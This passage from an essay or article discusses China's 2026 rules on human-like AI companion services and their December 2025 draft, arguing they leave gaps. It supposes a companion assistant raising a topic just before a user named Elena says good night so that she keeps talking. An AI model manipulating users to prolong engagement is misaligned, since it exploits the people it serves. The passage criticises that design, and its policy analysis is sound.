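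China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to the consent view. It would have required companies offering emotional companionship to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also said that companies may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. A rule about leaving would protect Elena once she has said good night, but the assistant could bring up the tomatoes five minutes earlier. The ban on design goals might not cover that either, because a company that doesn't care how its software keeps people talking can say addiction was never its goal.
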